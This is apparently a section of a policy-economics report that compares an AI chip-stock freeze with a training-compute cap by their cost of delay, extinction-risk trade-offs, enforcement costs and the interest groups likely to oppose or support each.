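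### Other estimates of AI's effect on growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the economy from effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more effective compute for inference supplies more "digital workers" to do them. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips. In this model, a training cap would mainly limit the range of tasks AI can do, while a chip freeze would limit both that range and the number of digital workers. Better algorithms would keep widening the range even under a cap on raw FLOP.

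GATE is a tool for testing assumptions, and its results depend on the settings a user chooses. It leaves out data quality and productivity growth outside AI. It also assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so it can't represent a market panic like the one in McCluskey's model.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures in 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045. AI that only assists people raised average growth from 1.8 to 2.0 percent a year. AI agents that replace workers and researchers raised it to 5.8 percent, with a median of 4.6, which is transformative but far below 30 percent. By 2045, the economy was about 3.6 times as large with these agents as with assistive AI.

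These results depended most on the number of AI workers that a unit of compute supports. They also depended heavily on the share of GDP invested in compute, and a chip freeze would block much of that investment. The estimate is higher because Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, that they can fully replace people and that displaced workers find other work, and because he sets no limit on the agents' electricity use.

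Other economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, applying the same approach with different readings of the evidence, got 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. These estimates are based on early studies of what AI could do, and models have improved greatly since, so the lowest are probably too low.

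### One year's delay, worked through

Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to US growth every year for ten years, and a limit makes all of that arrive a year late. Output is then 0.1 percent lower in each of the ten years, after which it catches up. With US GDP at about $30 trillion and future losses discounted at 8 percent a year:

- yearly loss: 0.1% × $30 trillion = $30 billion
- value today of ten such losses: $30 billion × 6.71 ≈ $200 billion

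This overstates the loss on Acemoglu's view, because much of his gain comes from spreading AI that already exists, which neither limit prevents.

For the high estimate, Sytsma calculated the value of self-multiplying agents arriving a year earlier. At the same discount rate, the median was 0.6 times a year's GDP, with a 5th percentile of 0.2 and a 95th of 3.8. But he measured this as the difference between each year's output and the next year's, which includes growth that would have happened without AI. Ordinary growth of 1.8 percent a year accounts for about 0.2 times GDP. Without it, the median falls to about 0.4 times GDP, or $12 trillion.

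| What AI adds | Cost to the US of one year's delay |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.16 points of growth a year | $200 billion to $320 billion |
| 0.68 points of growth a year | $1.4 trillion |
| Agents that replace workers, median simulation | $12 trillion |
| Agents that replace workers, 95th percentile | $110 trillion |

The chips freed by the example training cap would cost $5.7 billion a year if they all stood idle, and even the lowest estimate of the cost of delay is 35 times that. It is closer to the deadweight loss of the chip freeze, which is about $320 billion worldwide in the first year at an elasticity of 1. Whether delay accounts for most of the cost of a freeze therefore depends on which growth forecast is right.

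### How shares moved in September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.4 percent on Monday and the S&P 500 0.5 percent. It also reports that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo, and that losses at the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix pulled the main South Korean index down 3.3 percent. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that Micron and Sandisk, which also make memory, fell about 5 percent.

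Most hyperscalers' shares, by contrast, rose that morning. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up by 1.4 to 2 percent, though Amazon was down 1.6 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg that if progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have.

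This pattern doesn't match McCluskey's model, in which a pause would cut chipmakers' value by 56 percent. If Nvidia fell only because such a pause became more likely, the probability of one rose by about 6 percentage points, and hyperscalers should have lost about 2 percent and the S&P 500 about 1.7 percent. The comparison suggests that his model is too pessimistic about hyperscalers, but it is weak evidence about a strict pause because Amodei's call was not binding and Luria doubted that a real slowdown had begun.

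Other news also moved prices that day. Oil was rising because of the war in the Middle East, and Xinhua reports that traders saw an 88 percent chance of an interest rate rise that week. OpenAI had just postponed its share offering to 2027, which hurt SoftBank regardless of AI progress. For comparison, Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reports that an index of chip shares fell 15.7 percent over eight sessions in October, amid worries about interest rates and the cost of financing data centres.

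Share prices are also a poor measure of the cost to society. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe rose between 5 and 8 percent that Monday, after falling earlier on fears that AI rivals would undercut them. Part of their shareholders' gain is a loss to customers who would have paid less, and share prices don't reflect that loss.

### What lower risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of human extinction faster growth could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth by g a year and brings a yearly probability δ of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

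δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so v is about 6. Growth of 10 percent a year then justifies a risk of up to about 1.7 percent a year. As people get richer, v rises and they accept less risk.

A second version treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

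| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extinction risk, because there is a ceiling on how much better off consumption can make anyone. This weakens the case for taking the $110 trillion estimate of the cost of delay at face value, since that income would go to people who would already be very rich. Longer lives don't lose value in this way, so the acceptable risk rises sharply when AI also prevents deaths. A survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of extinction risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At a γ of 2, that risk is too high to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

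The same approach can turn the cost of a delay into the reduction in risk that would pay for it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the US government's usual value of about $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion. A year's delay is then worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by:

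- 0.006 percentage points, if the delay costs $200 billion
- 0.04 points, if it costs $1.4 trillion
- 0.35 points, if it costs $12 trillion

These figures count only people alive today, and counting future generations would lower them further. Including the medical progress that AI could bring would raise them. If AI halved a 1 percent annual death rate as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5 percent of the population, and would have to cut extinction risk by about half a percentage point to compensate.

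The larger disagreement is over whether delay reduces risk at all. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in his main case, and 8.1 percent on average across simulations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Delay likewise doesn't reduce risk if nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

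In the main scenario modeled in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause in AI development reduces total risk most at the start, and after about sixteen months a further pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is already dangerous, so pausing prolongs exposure to it, and new safety knowledge has less remaining risk to prevent. If developers move research chips into safety work during the pause, they gain safety knowledge about twice as fast. If they move all of them to serving customers, they gain it half as fast, and a pause stops being worthwhile sooner. The example training cap leaves that choice to developers, so the use that lowers prices for customers may also improve safety the least.

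Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the futures where it also raises living standards enormously. Someone who expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to growth probably has little reason to fear extinction, while someone who expects it to replace most researchers has more. Sytsma values the future in which AI replaces most researchers, but assumes that people have already solved its safety problems. Comparing his $12 trillion with a risk estimate from someone who expects only modest AI would therefore make delay look much worse than either view implies.

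## Comparing the two limits at equal strength

The cost of delay depends on how long a limit holds AI back, so comparing two limits requires first estimating how much each one slows development. The most common error is to skip that step and compare a severe stock limit with a mild training cap. For example, Buterin's emergency switch could cut the world's compute by 99 percent, which would close most AI services, while Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP was above the training compute of every model that existed when he proposed it. The cap appears to cost far less, but at first it would have slowed nothing. It is just as easy to make the opposite error by comparing a ceiling on chip production that nobody reaches with a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would cost more.

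A fairer measure is the cost per month of delay, which is the value a limit destroys divided by the number of months it delays a given level of AI capability. If two limits cause the same delay, society loses the same amount from models arriving late, so the comparison doesn't need an estimate of that very uncertain loss.

### How much each example limit slows research

The calculation requires an assumption about how research speed depends on compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips between research, safety work and customers. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed to 71 percent of its original level. In the model, a developer whose chips double every six months needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that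 outperforms top experts. Halving the research share adds 4.1 months, or 7.5 months if compute doesn't grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The same rule gives a delay for the example chip freeze. Suppose capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and the freeze costs every user the same proportion of chips. Without the freeze, research speed after t years is 2.5^(t/2). With it, the speed stays at 1. For the first year:

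- research done under the freeze: 1
- time the same research takes without the freeze: (2.5^(t/2) − 1) ÷ 0.458 = 1, where 0.458 is half of ln 2.5, so t = 0.82 years
- delay: 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 years, or about 2 months

After two years, the delay is about 7 months. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, the first year's delay would be 3.5 months instead of 2.

At an elasticity of 1, the deadweight loss of the freeze reaches a rate of $320 billion a year after twelve months. Because the loss grows gradually, it totals only about $90 billion over that first year. The table compares the freeze with the example training cap and with a limit that holds only frontier developers' research compute at its mid-2026 level, assuming that frontier research uses a quarter of all chips. The figure for the cap is the earlier estimate of $5.7 billion a year in idle chips, scaled up to the larger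 stock of 2026–27.

| Limit, over its first year | Delay at the frontier | Value lost | Loss per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chip freeze | About 2 months | $90 billion | $43 billion |
| Frontier research compute held at its mid-2026 level | About 2 months | $23 billion | $11 billion |
| Example training cap, if the freed chips stand idle | Up to 12 months | $14 billion | About $1 billion |
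| Example training cap, if all frontier R&D loses its value | Up to 12 months | $140 billion | $12 billion |

The two example limits are therefore far from equally strong. The cap could almost stop the frontier from advancing for a year, because few new models could beat the old ones. By the square-root rule, even switching off 90 percent of the world's chips would delay research by only about eight and a half months over the same year.

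The freeze is expensive because most of its effect falls on users who do no frontier research. By mid-2027 it would deny the world 47 million H100-equivalents. Frontier research would have used about 12 million of these, and the other 35 million would mostly have served customers. A longer freeze also costs more per month of delay. If growth would otherwise have continued at the same pace, a two-year freeze would cost about $1.2 trillion, or nearly $180 billion for each of the 7 months of delay.

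Even these figures make the freeze look too favorable, because frontier developers may outbid everyone else for chips. If their research compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take up 62 percent of the frozen stock after one year. Their research would not slow, and all other users would have a fifth of the chips they would have had without the freeze.

The cap's figures need a correction in the other direction. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes an "overhang" in which chips and methods keep improving while a rule holds back training, so progress jumps when the rule ends. A freeze leaves a smaller overhang, since nobody has built the extra chips. Part of the cap's twelve months of delay would therefore be temporary. Even if developers later made up three quarters of that delay, the cap with idle chips would cost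 about $5 billion per lasting month, still well below the freeze.

### Acting close to the harm

Economists usually advise regulators to target a harm as directly as they can. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 1999) compares a tax on pollution with a tax on the polluting industry's products. Both raise the products' prices, so people buy fewer of them, but only the pollution tax also gives factories a reason to fit scrubbers or change fuel. With plausible parameter values, the product tax achieved less than half the gain of the pollution tax. The gap widens when factories can easily switch to cleaner methods, and it disappears when each product always causes the same amount of pollution.

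A chip stock limit works like the product tax. It reduces all AI computing but gives a developer no reason to move chips from research to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute quite differently, so the ratio of research to other use isn't fixed, and it matters whether a limit targets research directly. However, Fullerton and colleagues leave out the cost of measuring pollution. They cite earlier work which found that the advantage of a precise tax shrinks as monitoring becomes more expensive.

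felipecalerof objects to moratoriums on data centres for much the same reason: they would hit deployment as much as training and R&D. They would slow the spread of weaker AI, which benefits the economy and gives institutions practice in adapting. They would also hit specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The alternative that felipecalerof proposes has three layers:

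- a hard cap on the total R&D compute each company may use in a year
- a progressive tax on R&D compute just below that cap, starting high enough to spare small companies
- a cap on single training runs, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one huge model

A company could earn a larger allowance by getting a safety case approved. In this scheme, the total matters more than the size of any one run because most of the work that produces better methods happens outside final training runs. felipecalerof acknowledges that companies could split into several entities, and that a limit per company holds back only the leaders while followers catch up.

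The mix of caps and taxes draws on an old question in economics. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed in 1974 that the two work equally well if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is then approximately

Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here C″ is how fast the cost of each extra unit rises, B″ is how fast the benefit of each extra unit changes (usually negative, because benefits tail off), and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. A positive Δ favours a price.

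Suppose each further month of slowdown costs $10 billion more than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of that cost is typically wrong by $20 billion. Under a tax, an error of that size makes companies slow down by two months too many or too few. If the benefit of each extra month falls by only $2 billion, the mistake does little harm, and the tax is better than a fixed quantity by 400 × (10 − 2) ÷ 200 = $16 billion. If the benefit falls by $50 billion a month, because the danger comes under control at a particular point, the fixed quantity is better by $80 billion.

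This is why felipecalerof recommends caps for catastrophic risks, which may appear suddenly at some level of capability, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses. Weitzman's formula contains no term for uncertainty about benefits, so uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not by itself favour either tool. But Weitzman adds that the case for a fixed quantity is stronger when costs and benefits tend to be high together. If AI is most dangerous in the futures where it is also most valuable, as Jones suggests, that also favours caps.

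### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal targets research directly. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how many hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless.

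In their example, the training cap lowers the capped share of computing from 66 to 20 percent. Of the 66 percent, 64 goes to capabilities R&D and 2 to serving customers in ways that also supply training data. Customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the shares for misuse monitoring and for other R&D each rise from 4 to 11 percent. The developer could serve 2.7 times as much customer demand with the same chips, whereas a freeze would leave it with fewer chips for every purpose than it had planned.

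Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent in Gan's scenario gives a delay of about nine months. The similarity of the two estimates is weak evidence for either, because Gan took the scenario's length from the AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal.

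A limit on the share of compute used for research also becomes less restrictive as the developer adds chips. If its chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer cut from 66 percent to 20 percent has as much research compute after sixteen months as it had before the limit.

Moving chips from research to customers makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan's model compares this harm with the harm of taking chips for safety work directly from customers. Taking chips from research does less harm if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of compute after the period of rapid development ends. It can also do less harm when research starts with a large share of compute. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, Gan finds that taking chips from research does less harm even if customers could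 use every chip research released.

Other groups have proposed similar rules. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested minimum shares of compute for particular uses, adjusted to measured capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would move compute from automated AI research to inference and new applications, but only after that research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

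### Whether compute limits stop better methods

All these limits rest on the assumption that less compute means slower research. Peter Barnett tests part of that assumption in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogues 36 training improvements from two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware, then checked whether the work would have fitted under a cap on either.

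FLOP caps and hardware caps block different discoveries. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these nine needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

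Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because half of the improvements would have been possible even under a cap of eight H100s. The example limits are much looser than the caps he tested. The training cap allows 250,000 times the compute used for the transformer, and the freeze leaves 31 million H100-equivalents in use.

In his data, the FLOP needed for new improvements also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware speed needed grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and caps around those levels might start to slow progress.

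The study's limitations could bias its result in either direction. It counts only published successes, so it misses failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, and it leaves out the work of closed developers such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. The study also examines whether each discovery would have been possible, not how many discoveries a developer makes in a year. Cutting a company's R&D compute could reduce the number of ideas it can test without making any single idea impossible to test, so the result doesn't refute felipecalerof's case for limiting total R&D compute.

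### The cost of checking

Rules that precisely target research need more checking. To enforce the chip freeze, inspectors have to count chips, which Scher and Thiergart think they could start doing at once by visiting data centres and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make them.

A training cap requires the same count, plus evidence of what the chips are doing. A data centre that only runs chatbots would have to show that it isn't training a model. Scher and Thiergart describe how it might keep a register of its jobs, let inspectors re-run a sample, and demonstrate that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. They judge this difficult, partly because rival governments would need a computing site that they all trust for the re-runs. Developers can also spread a large run over several sites, so inspectors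 may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example size.

Mistakes matter much less under the freeze than under a training cap. If inspectors overlook 1,000 H100s, their count of the world's stock is off by 0.003 percent. Under a training cap, the same 1,000 chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about four months.

Chip owners who never train large models would bear much of this cost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on Scher and colleagues' rule that larger clusters must move into monitored data centres. If governments don't trust the monitoring, they may as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of inference on those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the fallback when checks fail, and add that enforcement becomes more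 expensive as the threshold falls because more people can then break the rule.

There seems to be no published estimate of these costs, but the earlier figures give a break-even point. If the freed chips stand idle, the freeze costs about $76 billion more than the cap in the first year. Renting all the world's chips for that year without a freeze would cost about $670 billion. At an elasticity of 1, the cap therefore loses its advantage if failed checks force owners to switch off about 11 percent of the chips. The cap delays AI much longer than the freeze, so per month of delay the break-even point rises to just over half of the chips.

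A limit on research shares would need even more checking. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on verified accounts of how companies use compute. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. One very large training run is also harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments, which is why felipecalerof keeps a training cap as a backstop.

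### Who bears the costs

The table lists the costs of the two example limits without adjusting for their unequal strength. Cloud customers may lose more under the freeze than the table shows. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a frozen stock could raise prices more than the growth in chip sales implies.

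| Bearer | Example chip freeze | Example training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers | Rents about 2.5 times as high after one year | Rents up to 3 percent lower |
| Hyperscalers | Collect most of the scarcity rent | Slightly lower rents |
| Chip makers | Lose most sales until about 2029 | Lose sales only if AI companies invest less |
| Frontier developers | Gain from long leases, then pay much higher rents | Up to $14 billion in idle chips in the first year, and a smaller lead over followers |
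| Data centres that never train large models | Inspectors count their chips | Inspection, possible relocation, shutdown if checks fail |
| Public science | 56 to 92 percent of planned capacity after one year | Almost nothing now; large biology models may reach the cap from 2027 |
| Households | Dearer AI, possibly cheaper phones | Almost nothing |
| Countries that buy chips late | National plans stop partway | Cannot train models that compete at the frontier |
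| Future users of better AI | About 2 months' delay in the first year, 7 after two | Up to a year's delay in the first year |

A stock limit could still be less burdensome than a training cap in some circumstances. A cap of 10^24 FLOP or lower affects universities and start-ups, may need a ban on research into better methods, and gives inspectors many more sites to watch. At some point these burdens could exceed those of a moderate freeze on chip stocks. A freeze also compares better if checks on chip use are so unreliable that governments order widespread shutdowns.

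The comparison will change as frontier developers use more of the world's chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 80 percent of the world's compute, as Epoch AI projects, and still used 70 percent of it for R&D, their research would take up 56 percent of all compute. For the same delay, a freeze would cost about 1.8 times as much as a limit on research compute, down from four times today.

Savings on memory and power count for less than they appear to. Phone buyers could save $48 billion to $109 billion in 2027, about as much as the freeze's first-year loss, but most of that would be a transfer from memory makers. It could still be decisive for a government that cares mainly about household budgets. Avoiding the need to build power stations would be a saving for society as a whole.

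## Predicting who will organise against each limit

A limit that costs five companies $14 billion will probably face stronger organised opposition than one that costs a billion people $350 billion. Whether a group organises depends largely on how much each member stands to lose and how many members have to cooperate.

### Three theories of who organises

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually don't act on their shared interests. Suppose a rule hurts a million people. Someone who gives nothing to the campaign against it benefits from repeal as much as someone who gave, and one more donation barely changes the odds of repeal. A self-interested person therefore doesn't donate, even if all million would be better off if everyone did.

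Large groups overcome this problem by forcing people to join, as some unions do, or by offering benefits only to members. Doctors joined the American Medical Association for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and Olson thought its political power was a by-product of these services. Small groups have less trouble organising because each member's share of the gain can justify paying for the campaign. Most industries contain few firms, and of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A large company can campaign for its own interests without an association.

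Industries also seek rules that favour them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its regulation and benefits from it. US quotas on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler's explanation for why the industry sought quotas instead was that refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

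The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), as DeLong explains in *Models of Regulation* (1982). The examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter from Princeton.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Creation of US Social Security, 1935 |
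| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | Airline regulation that kept out new airlines until the 1970s |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | US tax reform of 1986, which closed loopholes |

The word "entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who has to mobilise a public that hasn't organised itself.

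### A training cap has few losers and many beneficiaries

The example training cap fits Wilson's entrepreneurial type well, because only about eight developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, while any gain in safety would go to everyone. If the freed chips stand idle, the five frontier developers lose up to $14 billion in the first year, or $2.8 billion each on average. Lowering the chance of a cap by one percentage point is worth up to an average of $28 million to each of them.

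The people whom a training cap would save from an AI disaster can't organise to support it, because they don't yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about future victims of gun violence.

Organised opponents usually win such contests. They can lose after a shocking event or when a skilled sponsor takes up the cause, and their best reply to a shock is to ask for more study until the public loses interest. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's essay on US environmental law, describes how the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader put pressure on Congress without organising consumers. He labelled votes as for or against consumers, and legislators feared that challengers would use the labels at the next election. Environmental campaigners also told voters that the car industry would pay for clean air. Campaigners for a training cap could similarly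 say that a few rich AI companies would pay for it.

The idea that crises produce regulation is so widely accepted that hardly anyone has tested it, according to *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017). Party rivalry can help or hinder regulation. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie tried to outdo each other on air pollution, and Melnick credits their rivalry with an unusually demanding Clean Air Act. But after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31 percent of Democrats and only 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, according to a survey cited in the British magazine Prospect. An AI accident that divided voters this way might not produce a training cap.

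If the training cap were set at 10^24 FLOP, the developers above it would include Swiss public universities and the non-profit Arc Institute, so a campaign against rich companies would be much harder to run.

### A chip freeze has both kinds of loser

At an elasticity of 1, the example chip freeze costs users of computing about $350 billion in its first year, made up of the $90 billion of lost value and roughly $260 billion in higher rents. If a billion people shared this cost equally, each would lose $350, and lowering the chance of a freeze by one percentage point would be worth $3.50 to each. Many would pay through higher prices for products without learning that the freeze had caused them.

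By Olson's reasoning, users would stay quiet. The oil quotas cost each American about $25 a year, roughly $200 in today's money, and they lasted from 1959 to 1973. But the freeze's cost would grow quickly, to more than $900 per user a year after twelve months, and people notice a daily limit on their chatbot. Olson's prediction is therefore more likely to hold in the first months than in later years.

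Nvidia's lobbying against a limit would also help users, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips and users want cheaper computing. Those interests could diverge under a looser limit. A production quota modestly below demand would let chipmakers charge more for each chip, so they might accept it even though users would pay more. American makers of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, endorsed the Montreal Protocol once they realised it could bring them windfall profits. Melnick adds that they were slow to do so and that Congress later taxed the profits away.

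Several other groups of suppliers have few enough members to organise easily. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory would have to find other buyers for much of their output, and power-station owners in the PJM region could no longer expect further rises in auction prices.

| Group | Example chip freeze | Example training cap | Means of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Gain from old leases, then pay much higher rents; likely to oppose | Idle chips and a smaller lead; may accept a cap that binds every rival | Money, expertise, access to officials |
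| Followers of the leading developers | Dearer computing; oppose | Can't match old models for some years, then compete on equal terms; divided | Support from their home governments |
| Chipmakers | Lose most sales until about 2029; strongest opponents | Small direct loss, but lower expected demand; oppose | Money, weight in trade policy |
| Memory makers | Lose their fastest-growing market; oppose | Little direct loss; mostly quiet | Weight in the South Korean economy |
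| Hyperscalers and other owners of existing chips | Collect scarcity rent but can't expand; divided | Slightly lower rents; quiet, except those that train frontier models | Money, business customers |
| Builders and their unions | Lose new data-centre projects; oppose | Lose only if investment falls | Local jobs and votes |
| Power companies | Lose expected growth in demand; oppose | Lose only if investment falls | Ties to state regulators |
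| Governments with compute plans | Plans stop partway; oppose, or demand a larger share | Can't compete at the frontier; divided | Refusal to join an agreement |
| Users of AI | Dearer or rationed services; quiet at first | Slightly cheaper computing, later models; quiet | Votes |
| Phone and PC makers | Cheaper memory; possible supporters | Almost no effect | Money, familiar brands |
| Residents near planned data centres | Fewer new sites; support | Almost no effect | Local votes, planning objections |

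Phone and PC makers are the least obvious supporters. Stigler found that vets obtained licensing laws later in states with many livestock farmers, presumably because these organised customers resisted. Device makers are likewise organised customers of the memory industry, though they might prefer an antitrust case against their suppliers to a worldwide freeze.

Residents are easier to organise than other members of the public because they live close together. They would gain from the freeze only where developers have not yet installed chips.

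### Developers that ask for limits

*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in September that leading developers wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they couldn't arrange alone. A simple reading of Wilson would instead predict that every frontier developer opposes a cap.

Stigler's argument offers one explanation, since the example training cap exempts the leaders' old models and so protects the leaders from newcomers for a few years. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that any rule exempting existing firms raises newcomers' relative costs.

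Evidence from other technology rules makes this plausible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the European Union's data-protection law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent and hurt smaller firms most. Another study found that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect. But as Melnick warns, a company that gains from a rule did not necessarily ask for it.

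Some developers may instead support a limit because they believe AI is dangerous, or because they expect regulation and, as companies often do, back the version they dislike least. Their position on the exemption for old models helps tell these motives apart. A developer seeking protection from newcomers would insist on the exemption, while one worried mainly about danger should be willing to give it up for its riskiest models.

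A cap that slowed revenue growth could also hurt some developers more than others. Anthropic, for example, needs rapid growth to cover its computing contracts, so it could suffer more than a rival with smaller commitments.

### Chipmakers and a cap that barely affects them

The example training cap would free chips equal to only about 2 percent of those sold in the year to mid-2026, so chipmakers might seem to have little reason to oppose it.

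Chipmakers' share prices depend on sales many years ahead. If half of frontier R&D lost its purpose, the chip surplus would rise to 11 percent of a year's sales. McCluskey's much stricter pause would cost chipmakers more dollars than it would cost developers. Stigler also noted that industries lobby over products that complement their own, as airlines do for airport subsidies. Better models make chips more valuable, so chipmakers don't want anyone to restrict the models.

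Hsiao reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested that the developers' alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. A chipmaker with this interest might say that, though Huang may also believe it.

A serious proposal for a stock limit could change Nvidia's position. Nvidia should prefer the training cap, which would cut its sales by 2 percent, to a stock limit, which would eliminate most of them.

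### Owners who could profit from a freeze

The hyperscalers' position depends heavily on who receives the scarcity rent. If owners keep their chips and the right to replace them, a freeze works much like the oil quotas Stigler described, because it raises the price of what they own and shuts out new competitors. Auctioning the permits would take that gain away. The hyperscalers would lose growth in either case, so they might not support even a freeze that lets them keep the rent.

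Any agency that hands out replacement rights would also attract requests from many other groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would give many powerful groups, not only AI firms, a single place to lobby for rules that suit them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Similarly, small cloud companies would probably win extra chips, and hospitals, universities and armies would ask for exemptions.

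### Objections to the theory

Wilson thought a single explanation of regulation was about as unhelpful as a single explanation of disease. He stressed that ideas matter too, including what officials learned at college a decade or two earlier. Industry power does not easily explain why the United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, because deregulation removed barriers that protected existing firms.

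Environmental groups are another exception. The Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to 553,000 about a decade later, and Melnick argues that such groups survive largely because members who believe in the cause give small sums. Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic groups. Campaigns against AI risk are more like those groups than like trade associations.

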